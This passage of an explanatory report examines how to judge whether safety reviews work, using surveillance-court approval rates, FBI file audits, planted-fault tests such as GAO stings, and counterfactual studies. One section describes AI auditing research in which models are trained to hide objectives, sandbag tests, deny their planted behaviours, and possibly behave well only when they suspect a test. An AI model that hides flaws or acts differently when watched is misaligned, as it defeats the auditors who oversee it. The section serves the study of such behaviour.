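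- Dated findings. Each entry should give the reviewer's original wording, the severity and the exact version tested. If the developer numbers the findings in order, outsiders can see when one is missing. OpenAI dated its first Critical finding on Astra to the day, but not the outside tests in the system card.
- The provisional decision. Before the results arrive, the developer should record whether it expects to release the model, on what terms, and which results would change its mind. Without this, nobody can tell whether "restricted release" was a response to the tests or the plan all along.
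- The final decision. The record should give the date, the people or posts responsible, and the response to each serious finding. Later corrections should stay separate. On 9 September, six days after launching Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's warning about how little an absence of failures proves. Because OpenAI logged the change, readers can ask whether its leaders had the fuller warning when they approved the release.
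- Dissent. Testers, staff and members of the advisory group should be able to record an objection in their own words, and the decision owner should have to answer it. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o mentions the testers' doubts only in summary, and the Astra card gives the leadership's conclusion without saying whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

Some of this would be risky to publish immediately. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report private partly because it could help attackers, and staff may write less frankly if they expect their words to become public. A developer could leave out names and give the complete record to an outside body on the day of the decision, then publish it once the sensitive details no longer matter. For the GPT-4o update, a few lines would have been enough, covering what the testers wrote and when, who read it before 24 April, and why that person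 decided to launch anyway.

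## What approval and rejection rates can and cannot show

Few organisations publish decision records, so outsiders often have only totals, such as how many launches a committee considered and how many it refused. A committee that approves everything may be a rubber stamp, or it may be so strict and predictable that nobody sends it a proposal it would refuse.

Suppose engineers at each of two companies plan 100 launches, 30 of them with serious faults. At the first company, the engineers know the committee will find the faults, so they repair 20 of the faulty products and abandon the other 10. The committee then approves all 90 launches it sees. At the second company, the committee approves everything, so the engineers submit all 100 launches without fixing the faults. Both committees have a 100% approval rate, although only the first prevented the 30 faulty launches.

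### A court that almost never refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether federal agencies may secretly monitor suspected spies and terrorists. It protects civil liberties rather than physical safety, but few reviewers have left such good records of their decisions. Its judges usually hear only from the government.

Between 1979 and 2012, agencies submitted 33,900 requests to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and its judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argues that this rate is not evidence of neglect. Applications take government lawyers time, and weak ones damage their credibility with judges they will meet again. After thousands of applications, the lawyers also have a good idea of what the judges will accept. They therefore have little reason to file a request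 they expect to lose.

Clarke finds similar rates in other proceedings where judges hear only one side. Between 1968 and 2012, judges approved 99.93% of the 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps. The surveillance court is not unusual in approving nearly every request, although Clarke concedes that a critic could call the other proceedings rubber stamps too.

His explanation requires predictable judges, but not necessarily strict ones. Government lawyers could also have learned that the judges approve almost anything, in which case they would have no reason to hold back weak requests. The approval rate would be close to 100% either way.

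### What happens before the final application

The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), described its procedure in letters to members of Congress. The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff looks for weaknesses, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff then tell the government which way the judge is leaning. The government can add facts, ask for less, request a hearing or give up. The official approval rate counted only the final applications.

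Walton reported that the court's questions or action led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013. The figure covers changes to the government's information or to the powers the court granted, but not corrections of typing errors. For all of 2013, Lawfare gives the official figures as 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, of which none were denied and 34, or about 2%, were modified. The percentages differ so much mainly because Walton also counted changes made before the final application.

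In *The Data on FISA Warrants*, Brenner (2013) took Walton's figure to mean that the court "bounces" a quarter of applications. That overstates the figure, since the court may have approved most of these applications after a modest change. Walton warned that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO that the figure was practically useless without a better sense of what the court objected to.

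Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *FISA Court* (2013) suggests a less flattering interpretation, in which the court and the government work too closely together. A judge who asks for more evidence may be enforcing the law or helping the government complete its paperwork. It would help to know how many changes narrowed the surveillance and how many only improved its justification.

Since 2015 the law has required the federal courts to publish their own counts. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an application as denied if the government withdrew it after learning that the court would not grant it. It counts a modification as substantive if, for example, the court shortened the surveillance, changed the description of the target or required the government to report back. The Department of Justice (2026) gives figures for 2025 on both bases.

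| Applications counted | Total | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final, for electronic surveillance | 250 | 242 | 8 | Not given | 0 |
| Proposed, for electronic surveillance or physical searches | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

The court approved every final application for electronic surveillance, but granted only 61% of proposed applications unchanged. Comparing this 61% with Walton's figures does not show that the court has become stricter, because Walton included cases in which the government only added facts to its application, and the newer counts leave them out.

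### Errors in the files behind the applications

A judge can question an application closely and still rely on false statements in it. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the court relies on the government's declaration that the facts are sound. The FBI introduced the Woods Procedures in 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. An agent must keep a file with a document to support every factual statement and sign a form confirming that the statements are accurate. A supervisor must also check the file and sign before the application goes to the court.

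In *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, the Justice Department's inspector general, Horowitz (2020), reported that when his auditors asked for the files behind 29 applications, the FBI could not find four of them. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in all of the other 25 applications, about 20 per application on average. FBI policy had required both signatures on each of the 29 applications, and the court had approved them all.

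The auditors used their judgement to choose applications from eight field offices, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole FBI. They checked only whether each file supported the application, and did not look for evidence elsewhere or decide which problems mattered. When the Justice Department reviewed the same applications, it found many of the missing documents. *Justice Department Completes Review of Errors in FISA Applications* (Gordon, 2020) reports that the department identified two material errors, meaning errors relevant to whether there was probable cause for the surveillance, but thought neither invalidated the court's approval.

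The final audit reports 209 errors, four of which the department considered material. The Washington Times (2021) reports that the 209 errors occurred in 27 of the applications. The department had an interest in judging its own errors minor, but many plainly were minor. Of the 63 errors it called non-material in the first 14 applications it reviewed, 29 were typing errors or inconsistent dates.

The Washington Times (2020) adds that those 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which the department flagged 64, or 2.4%. Many applications can therefore contain errors even when few statements are wrong. With about 190 statements per application, a 1% error rate would put at least one error in 85% of applications, if errors were independent.

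| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 99.97% of requests approved, 1979–2012 | Rulings on final applications | Whether the government improved, withdrew or never filed weak requests |
| 24.4% of matters changed, July–September 2013 | How often the court's involvement led to a substantive change | How much the changes mattered |
| Problems in all 25 applications with files | Whether the FBI followed its accuracy procedure | Whether any problem affected a ruling |
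| 64 of about 2,651 statements flagged | The error rate per statement | Which important facts the FBI omitted |
| 4 of 209 errors material | The Justice Department's view of their importance | Whether the court would have agreed |

The surveillance court's questions led to changes, so it was not simply a rubber stamp. But the FBI's accuracy check was largely procedural for the applications that the inspector general's office audited. Supervisors were supposed to confirm that every statement had support in the file, but the office found little evidence that they had checked thoroughly. The court could question the government about the law and the strength of its case and still miss errors that only someone reading the underlying documents would notice.

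### No holds in 20 releases

The surveillance court's approval rate is ambiguous even though it is based on tens of thousands of requests. An AI developer may have only 20 releases, so its approval rate would also carry the uncertainty of a small sample.

Suppose the developer held back none of the 20. If each release had the same independent chance *h* of a hold, the chance of seeing no holds would be (1 − *h*)²⁰. The largest value of *h* that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

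$$h = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

If a developer has held none of its 20 releases, its true rate of holds could still be as high as about 14%, on a one-sided 95% bound. A developer that would hold one release in ten has a 12% chance of holding none in 20. When there are no holds among a larger number of releases, an assessor can estimate the bound by dividing three by that number. The bound is about 5% for 60 releases and about 1% for 300.

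The calculation treats all releases alike. If 18 of the 20 were minor updates, the developer has made only two major releases and held neither, so the bound for major releases is 78%. Such a record provides almost no evidence of what the developer would do with a dangerous new model.

### Why serious findings tell more than clean reviews

An assessor can learn more by looking separately at the launches in which reviewers reported a serious problem. In this invented example, committees at two companies each reviewed 40 launches and held four.

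| Committee | Held after a serious finding | Held without one | Overall rate of holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 of 4 | 1 of 36 | 10% |
| South | 0 of 4 | 4 of 36 | 10% |

The overall rates are identical, but only the North committee's serious findings seem to have affected launches. To measure the strength of this evidence, suppose that any launch has a 5% chance of being held for unrelated reasons, such as a late supplier. Suppose also that a serious finding raises that chance to 60% if the review is substantive, but leaves it at 5% if the review is procedural.

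The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed record is under each hypothesis. For three holds in four serious cases, it is

$$\frac{0.60^3 \times 0.40}{0.05^3 \times 0.95} \approx 730,$$

so North's record favours a substantive review by about 730 to 1. For no holds in four, the ratio in the other direction is

$$\frac{0.95^4}{0.40^4} \approx 32,$$

so South's record favours a procedural review by about 32 to 1. Two holds in four would favour a substantive review by about 26 to 1, while one hold would barely favour either hypothesis.

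The other 36 launches don't affect these ratios, because a launch without a serious finding has a 5% chance of a hold under both hypotheses. Even many clean reviews therefore don't help show whether a company would have acted on a serious finding.

The odds that a review is substantive depend on what the assessor believed beforehand as well as on these ratios. Someone who thought that only one review in ten was substantive would start at odds of 1 to 9, and North's record would raise them to about 81 to 1. The ratios themselves depend on the assumed 60%. If a serious finding raised the chance of a hold only to 30%, three holds in four would still favour a substantive review by about 160 to 1, but no holds in four would favour a procedural one by only 3.4 to 1, because even a substantive review would often fail to stop a launch.

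The calculation rests on three further assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

- The cases are independent. If the same battery fault held up three products and the director made one decision about all of them, the assessor has one hold to count. A single hold favours a substantive review by 12 to 1.
- Somebody judged severity without knowing the decision. A company with a useless review might hold three launches out of 60 by chance, then label the findings on those three "serious" because the launches were held. Adding one serious finding from a launch that went ahead would give three holds in four. The assessor can prevent this by giving the findings, without the decisions, to another engineer to grade.
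- No other source raised the same alarm. Suppose the company's own engineers also noticed each fault, and their warnings alone would have given the launch a 40% chance of a hold. Three holds in four would then favour a substantive review by only 2.25 to 1.

The public cases from AI developers are a poor basis for the calculation because the developers largely chose which findings to disclose. An assessor needs every serious finding from a fixed period, or a random sample of those findings.

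Even a complete set of cases can show only whether decisions depend on findings, not whether the findings are accurate. Submitting a case with a known flaw can expose inaccurate reviewers, as it did when an ethics board approved a fake study.

### What a rejection target would do

A manager who worries about rubber stamps might tell a committee to reject at least 10% of launches. Suppose five launches in 100 have a serious fault, and the committee catches three of them without any false alarms. It must then reject seven more to meet the quota. If it picks them at random from the remaining 97, it will stop an average of 0.14 faulty launches and 6.86 sound ones. Using the earlier values of a 10-unit gain from each sound launch and a 100-unit loss from each faulty one, the extra rejections avoid about 14 units of loss and give up about 69 units of gain.

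Random rejections make a committee look tougher, but they also make its decisions depend less on whether a product is dangerous. If *a* and *b* are again the chances that reviewers flag a faulty and a sound system, rejecting a random share *r* of the unflagged launches reduces the difference between the two systems' rejection rates from *a* − *b* to (*a* − *b*)(1 − *r*).

A committee with a rejection target could meet it by rejecting small projects whose managers won't complain, or engineers could submit a few hopeless proposals for it to turn down. Reviewers who had met the target by November might be more lenient in December. The target would also penalise a strict committee whose reputation had already persuaded engineers to fix their products before submitting them.

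A target for the number of findings has similar effects. Reviewers can split one fault into five findings or pad a report with minor findings about spelling, and they have less reason to spend a week investigating one difficult hazard. Modification counts can be manipulated too. If the surveillance court had to modify a quarter of all requests, government lawyers could ask for 90 days of surveillance when they needed 60 and let the judge shorten it.

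Even a target for completed reviews can displace their purpose. The FBI required the chief lawyer in each field office to check the accuracy of at least one surveillance application a year, and the Justice Department did its own checks. Horowitz found that reports on 42 applications from the eight offices listed about 390 problems in 39 of them. Some offices may have responded with corrections or training, and the Justice Department used its results to train its lawyers. But FBI headquarters tracked the field offices' reports only to confirm that the offices had done the reviews, and did not analyse the combined results. If it had, it could have learned of the problems in its files years before the inspector general reported them.

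### Better figures to ask for

- Changes between first submission and approval. The organisation should keep the first version of each proposal and record what changed, who asked for it and why. An assessor can then separate changes to the product, or to the terms of its release, from changes to the paperwork.
- Withdrawals. The count should start with the first submission and include proposals that people withdrew after an informal warning, as the federal courts' figures do. It will still miss projects that engineers abandoned before submitting anything, so the assessor should ask them for examples and for documents from the time.
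- Responses by severity. For each grade of finding, the organisation should give the number of launches it stopped, delayed, restricted, repaired or allowed to proceed unchanged. The grades should date from before the decisions, and any later downgrade should appear separately.
- Errors in approved cases. Someone outside the review should recheck a random sample and report the share of cases with an error, the share of individual statements that were wrong, and the number of errors that could have changed the decision. The reviewers and their managers shouldn't be the only people deciding which errors belong in that last group.

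## Testing a review with planted problems

Someone who rechecks approved cases may overlook the same faults the reviewers did. An assessor can avoid this by planting a known fault in the material under review. The assessor then knows what the reviewers should find, and can tell whether they missed it without waiting for an accident.

A planted problem also shows separately whether the reviewers report it and whether the decision owner acts on their report. An overall approval rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

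### How to run the test

Suppose the maker of an infusion pump wants to test its launch committee. It appoints a coordinator who has no part in the launch and tells one senior person, who has the authority to stop the test. Nobody else knows when the test will happen or what it will contain.

1. The coordinator chooses faults that resemble real ones. Repair records, recalls and near misses are good sources. One fault might be an alarm that stays silent when the battery runs low, and another a test report that leaves out the failed runs.
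2. Three engineers from outside the committee grade each fault's severity separately. The coordinator drops any fault they can't agree on, and they write down in advance what would count as finding each of the others.
3. The coordinator puts the faults into some of the files and sample pumps, leaves others unaltered, and seals a dated list.
4. For each fault, the coordinator records whether the reviewers noticed it, whether they reported it and what the launch director did about it.
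5. Once the director has decided, and before any pump ships, the coordinator reveals the faults and accounts for every altered pump by its serial number.

The unaltered pumps are included to measure false alarms, because a committee that objected to every pump would score perfectly on the faulty ones.

Removing a planted problem takes as much planning as inserting it. In a 2022 test of controls on radioactive material, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) paid two vendors for a dangerous quantity. GAO then refused the shipments on delivery and made sure the material went back safely.

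The records from step 4 show where the review broke down. Suppose the coordinator plants 12 faults.

| Stage | Faults | Share of the previous stage | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 12 | | |
| Noticed | 5 | 42% | Better tests, more time, different expertise |
| Reported | 4 | 80% | Protection for reviewers, clearer rules on what to report |
| Acted on | 2 | 50% | A decision owner who has to respond to each finding |

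The company acted on only two of the 12 faults. If better tests doubled the number that reviewers noticed and nothing else changed, the company would still act on only four. To tell a fault that nobody noticed from one that nobody reported, the coordinator needs notes that reviewers made during the review, because people can easily persuade themselves that they had partly noticed a fault once it is revealed.

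### An invented medical device

Before researchers can test most new drugs or devices on people in the United States, an institutional review board has to approve the study. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how GAO's investigators tested three private boards with a made-up study.

The investigators invented a company with a mailbox for an address and a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the "significant risk" examples published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They wrote a vague study plan from material on the internet and forged a researcher's CV and medical licence. They dealt with the boards only by email and fax.

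One board approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe" and recorded that no risk assessment was necessary, because the company claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A quick search of the FDA's database would have found no such clearance. The plan also mentioned animal studies, which the board never saw. The board asked for one change, a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. Anyone counting modifications would have taken that request as a sign of an active reviewer.

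The other two boards refused. One asked to see the animal results. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and one of its members called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The boards did much worse on the forged credentials. Two of the three objected to the study, but none questioned the CV or the licence. Those two might have checked the credentials later, but the investigators withdrew the study before either reviewed it further. The result also isn't an estimate for review boards in general, because the investigators picked three that asked for relatively little initial paperwork.

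The investigation also tested the Department of Health and Human Services. The department approved the fake company's formal promise to follow the rules on human research, although GAO had also invented the ethics board named on the application. Officials told Kutz's team that they didn't check whether applications were true. They expected to catch any lies later, when the company applied for federal money. But representatives of one board that rejected the device said the department's approval number, issued without any such check, had made the company look credible.

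Coast IRB, which approved the study, announced the following month that it would close once other boards had taken over its work, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The test exposed a serious failure, but it covered only one decision.

### Nine errors in a medical paper

A much larger experiment, at the medical journal BMJ, measured how many errors each peer reviewer found. Peer reviewers are outside experts who assess papers before a journal's editor decides whether to publish them. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of medical trials, disguised their origin, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. The errors made the papers so poor that a good reviewer should have recommended rejecting them.

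About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to a one-day workshop, a self-teaching package, or no training. Everyone received the first paper before any training. Those who continued received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers missed around 70% of the major errors planted in three papers. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made a small difference.

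| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the third paper, the remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' starting scores and the number of comparisons. Yet 114 of the 141 workshop participants who gave an opinion expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

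Reviewers' recommendations were better than their lists of errors. On the second paper, 76% of untrained reviewers and 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection. A reviewer needs to find only one or two fatal errors to recommend rejection, and Schroter and colleagues think some may have stopped looking once they had enough. If the editor rejects the paper for good, the errors the reviewers missed do no harm at that journal. But if a company ships the pump after repairing only the three faults its committee reported, the other six remain.

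Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. Biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, was the error they found most often in all three papers. If each reviewer had an independent one-in-three chance of finding each error, two reviewers would together find five of the nine on average, but two who both found only the biased randomisation would do little better than one reviewer.

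### Airport screening and nuclear licences

Covert government tests are useful for studying what happens after a test finds a weakness. At American airports, undercover testers try to get guns and imitation bombs past the screeners. The Washington Times (2015) reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 such tests by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. In testimony about his office's checkpoint tests, Inspector General Roth attributed the failures to technology and procedures as well as human error, so retraining screeners would have addressed only part of the problem.

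The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for the screening, also runs its own tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes a process that TSA set up in 2015 to fix system-wide weaknesses. TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of them through this process, and officials had sometimes taken up to seven months just to assign one to an office. Better tests would not have helped, because the inspectors had already found and reported the problems. In 2019, TSA changed its rules to require that each weakness have an owner within 60 days.

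Many of TSA's tests were also less informative than one would expect from their number. GAO calculated detection rates, which are classified, for 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year. That many independent tests of a random sample would have estimated the national detection rate to within about one percentage point. But TSA later concluded that the results its airport and headquarters staff had collected were too unreliable for national analysis. GAO had raised doubts about how secret and consistent the airports' tests were. In 2020 TSA introduced a new programme with specially trained teams, standard test objects and a nationally representative sample of airports.

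The tests of nuclear licensing show what an assessor can learn by testing again. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports on three invented companies that applied for licences to hold radioactive material. GAO rented an empty unit for each and didn't try to make it look like a working business. Officials who visited two of the companies asked enough questions to stop the applications. At the third, the official accepted the company's assurances, and the company got its licence.

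The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by training officials, and in 2019 it issued guidance that requires in-person visits to all unknown applicants. It did not adopt another recommendation, to make sellers of this category of material confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator. In the 2022 test, GAO's investigators avoided the site visit by using forged licences instead of applying for real ones. Two American vendors accepted their orders, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. A third order failed because someone identified the licence as fraudulent.

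In March 2024 the commissioners could not agree on a rule to require the confirmation, and GAO still listed its recommendation as open in March 2026. The commissioners may have had reasons for not requiring it. The regulator says this category of material can cause permanent injury after several hours of exposure but is unlikely to kill. GAO is more concerned about contamination, which it says could cost billions of dollars. A covert test can show that a weakness exists, but the people responsible still have to decide how serious it is.

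### AI models with a hidden flaw

Researchers test AI auditors in a similar way with auditing games, in which they train a flaw into a model for the auditors to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model they had trained to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored. Three of the teams found the flaw, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

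All four teams examined the same model, so their success shows little about other flaws. In a separate exercise, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access, which lets auditors study a model's answers but not its internal workings, wasn't enough to identify these models.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI system as the auditor, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, with four models for each behaviour. The behaviours included flattering every user, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting fake solutions to programming problems as complete. The researchers also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour.

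The AI auditor examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined or altered a model's internal activity did less well, though some helped with particular behaviours.

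The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type best represents future advanced models, so neither figure can serve as the detection rate for a real audit.

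A tool can also help an auditor find one flaw while making another harder to find. When the auditor could read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in many scenarios, the auditor identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But it identified a model's hidden concern for animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Auditors that read the summaries asked the model far fewer questions of their own.

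Some audits failed even though the evidence had turned up. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. A human committee that made this mistake would have the right observation in its notes but report the wrong problem. The coordinator should therefore record misread evidence separately from evidence that nobody saw.

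The scoring is generous, since an auditor gets credit for one correct guess even if it also made nine wrong ones. The success rates come from models with planted flaws, so they don't show how often the auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. The original model may also have had flaws of its own, and an auditor would get no credit for finding one of those.

AuditBench measures only detection. To test a developer's release process, someone would have to plant a flaw in a copy of a model due for release and check whether the auditors' finding reached the person who could hold back the release. The developer would need to keep that copy away from customers throughout the test.

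### What 5 out of 12 can show

If reviewers find 5 of 12 planted faults, their detection rate is 42%. With so few faults, luck has a large effect. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The lower end, *p*<sub>L</sub>, is the rate at which reviewers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding five or more faults. The upper end, *p*<sub>U</sub>, is the rate at which they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding five or fewer:

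$$\sum_{k=5}^{12}\binom{12}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{12-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{12}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{12-k}=0.025.$$

The solutions are about 15% and 72%.

| Faults planted | Faults found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 26% |
| 12 | 5 | 42% | 15% to 72% |
| 12 | 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 60 | 25 | 42% | 29% to 55% |
| 120 | 50 | 42% | 33% to 51% |

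In the earlier launch example, a review with a 10% false-alarm rate had to catch more than 19% of defects to have any value. The interval for 5 out of 12 includes rates above and below 19%. A test of this size can show that a review finds almost nothing, but it can't show that a review is good. Even reviewers who find all 12 faults might miss a quarter of such faults in the long run.

The overall rate can also hide the most important result. If four of the 12 faults could kill a patient and the reviewers missed all four, the assessor should report that before the overall rate of 42%. The interval for those four faults alone runs from 0% to 60%.

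These intervals assume that each fault is a separate test. Five faults in the same piece of software may amount to one test, because a committee in which nobody can read the code will miss them all. AuditBench has the same limitation. It ran 896 attempts with each set of tools, but on only 14 behaviours, so they provide much less evidence about other behaviours than 896 separate tests would.

A detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose the reviewers who found 5 of the 12 planted faults also found 10 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the pump had about 10 ÷ 0.42 = 24 real faults, and the reviewers missed 14. The two ends of the interval give a range of 4 to 56 missed faults. That range is too wide for planning repairs, but it is a good reason not to assume that the reviewers found every real fault.

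### How the test itself can mislead

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model narrowly to have one flaw may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops by itself. The BMJ's test papers were also worse than the papers its reviewers would normally have received. When the planted faults are easier, the detection rate is an upper limit on the rate for real faults. Reviewers who miss easy faults have a serious problem, but finding them doesn't show that reviewers would find harder ones.

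Planted faults can also be too hard to find. According to ABC News, John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, complained to Congress that testers know the agency's procedures and can hide things better than "the best terrorists". If he was right, the published failure rates made screening look worse than it was against ordinary attackers.

An assessor can reduce both problems by using real faults that an earlier review missed. For example, OpenAI could run the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 through its current launch tests, though it would have to disguise the update because its staff remember it so well.

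Reviewers who expect a test may look harder than usual, which makes the detection rate too high. Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers that the papers were part of a study. Some discovered that the papers came from published articles and either assumed they must be good or searched more carefully for errors. In an earlier experiment, researchers put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 400 reviewers, whom the journal did not warn. A few reviewers found four or five errors, but many found none. Martyn (2011), one of the researchers, retells the experiment in *Peer review* as a conversation with Socrates.

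If tests continue at unpredictable times, the extra care may last, which would be a real benefit of testing. The coordinator should also watch the false-alarm rate, because nervous reviewers can raise their score by reporting everything. Reviewers may also dismiss a real fault as another test. The company can prevent this by requiring everyone to treat each finding as real until the coordinator says otherwise.

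Deception can also damage goodwill. According to Martyn, when the journal told the 400 reviewers what it had done, some felt tricked and wrote angry letters. A company can ask reviewers to agree in advance to occasional tests without telling them when. But those who agree may be better reviewers than the rest, so their results may overstate how well the whole group performs. In the training experiment, 609 of the 1,256 reviewers considered took part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. More reviewers will probably agree if the company reports results for the committee as a whole and doesn't use them to punish individuals.

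An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a pump's broken alarm stays silent whether or not anyone is testing it. That possibility was one reason Apollo Research put little weight on GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. AuditBench's models resist admitting their flaws, but none of the 14 planted behaviours is to behave well whenever the model suspects a test. If a dangerous model did that, auditors would probably find its flaw less often than AuditBench's figures suggest.

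Researchers could plant that kind of concealment too and report its detection rate separately. A large gap between the two rates would mean the auditors rely on models not noticing the test. A clean audit would then give little assurance about a model whose reasoning often mentions being tested.

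## Comparing what happens with and without the review

Planted problems show how many faults reviewers catch, but not whether the review makes anyone safer. The engineers might have found the same faults themselves, or repaired them only because they knew reviewers were coming. An assessor therefore needs a counterfactual comparison between what happened with the review and an estimate of what would have happened without it. This estimate is hard to make because prevented accidents can't be observed, so a company that credits its review with preventing ten accidents can't have counted them directly.

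### Five designs and what they assume

Suppose a health service wants to know whether reviewing infusion pumps before use reduces dosing errors. Hospitals that already review their pumps may well have fewer errors than hospitals that don't, but that could be because they have more nurses or newer equipment. The table lists five designs that deal with this problem, roughly from strongest to weakest.

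| Design | What it compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Hospitals that a lottery sends to review, and the rest | There are enough hospitals for luck to even out, and a review at one doesn't affect another |
| Staggered introduction | Hospitals that have started reviews and those still waiting, in an order set by lottery | Nothing else changes on the same timetable |
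| Threshold | Pumps just above the line that triggers a review and pumps just below it | Nobody can move a pump across the line |
| Two independent panels | Two panels' verdicts on the same pump | Both see the same material and don't confer |
| Provisional decision | What the owner intended before the review and what the owner decided after it | The stated intention was sincere, and nothing else changed the owner's mind |

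Researchers call the staggered design a stepped wedge. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* defines it as a design in which groups move from the old arrangement to the new one in random order until all of them have it. Errors may be falling everywhere for other reasons, so the hospitals still waiting provide a comparison.

Comparing products just above and just below a review threshold can work almost as well as assigning reviews by lottery. If pumps that deliver more than 500 millilitres an hour need a full committee review, a pump rated at 510 gets the review and one rated at 490 doesn't, though the two are probably much alike. But engineers who dislike the committee may design a pump to deliver 499. A cluster of products just under the threshold would suggest that they do. Even without such avoidance, the comparison shows the review's effect only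 on pumps near the threshold, not on the most powerful ones.

Comparing two panels' verdicts shows how much the verdict depends on who gives it, but not what would have happened without a review. A provisional decision is weak evidence because it relies on one person's account of their own intentions, but a company can use it for a single launch.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with sand, rocks and gravel. The money came from a national programme, and village officials could steal some of it by billing for materials they never bought. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. Villages in randomly chosen areas learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The auditors would read their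 results aloud at an open village meeting.

To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig ten sample holes in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. Other surveyors checked local prices and wages. He also built four short test roads to measure how much sand and gravel is lost even without theft.

In villages with the usual low chance of an audit, about 28% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with about 19% in villages where an audit was certain. For the roads alone, one version of the analysis gives a reduction of under five percentage points, which could be due to chance, but when Olken included culverts and retaining walls, every version gave about nine.

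The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. One village in each selected area had already been audited, but Olken found no significant difference between those villages and the others. The reduction therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit, not from anything the auditors told people to fix. An assessor who traced each finding to a decision would have missed this anticipatory effect, because most of the findings didn't exist when the engineers measured it.

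Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as an irregular expenses ledger or a missing receipt. Villages that auditors scored better on administration had less money missing, so the scores carried some information about the roads, even though an outsider could easily have concluded from the findings that the audits were paperwork.

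Officials also adapted by giving more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken suggests that this may have replaced stealing, though he notes that officials may simply have trusted relatives to work harder. He had also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, with little average effect. In a 2020 working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalyse the experiment and find that greater participation did reduce missing spending, but only in villages where an audit was not guaranteed. An official review may therefore displace some of the checking that other people would have done.

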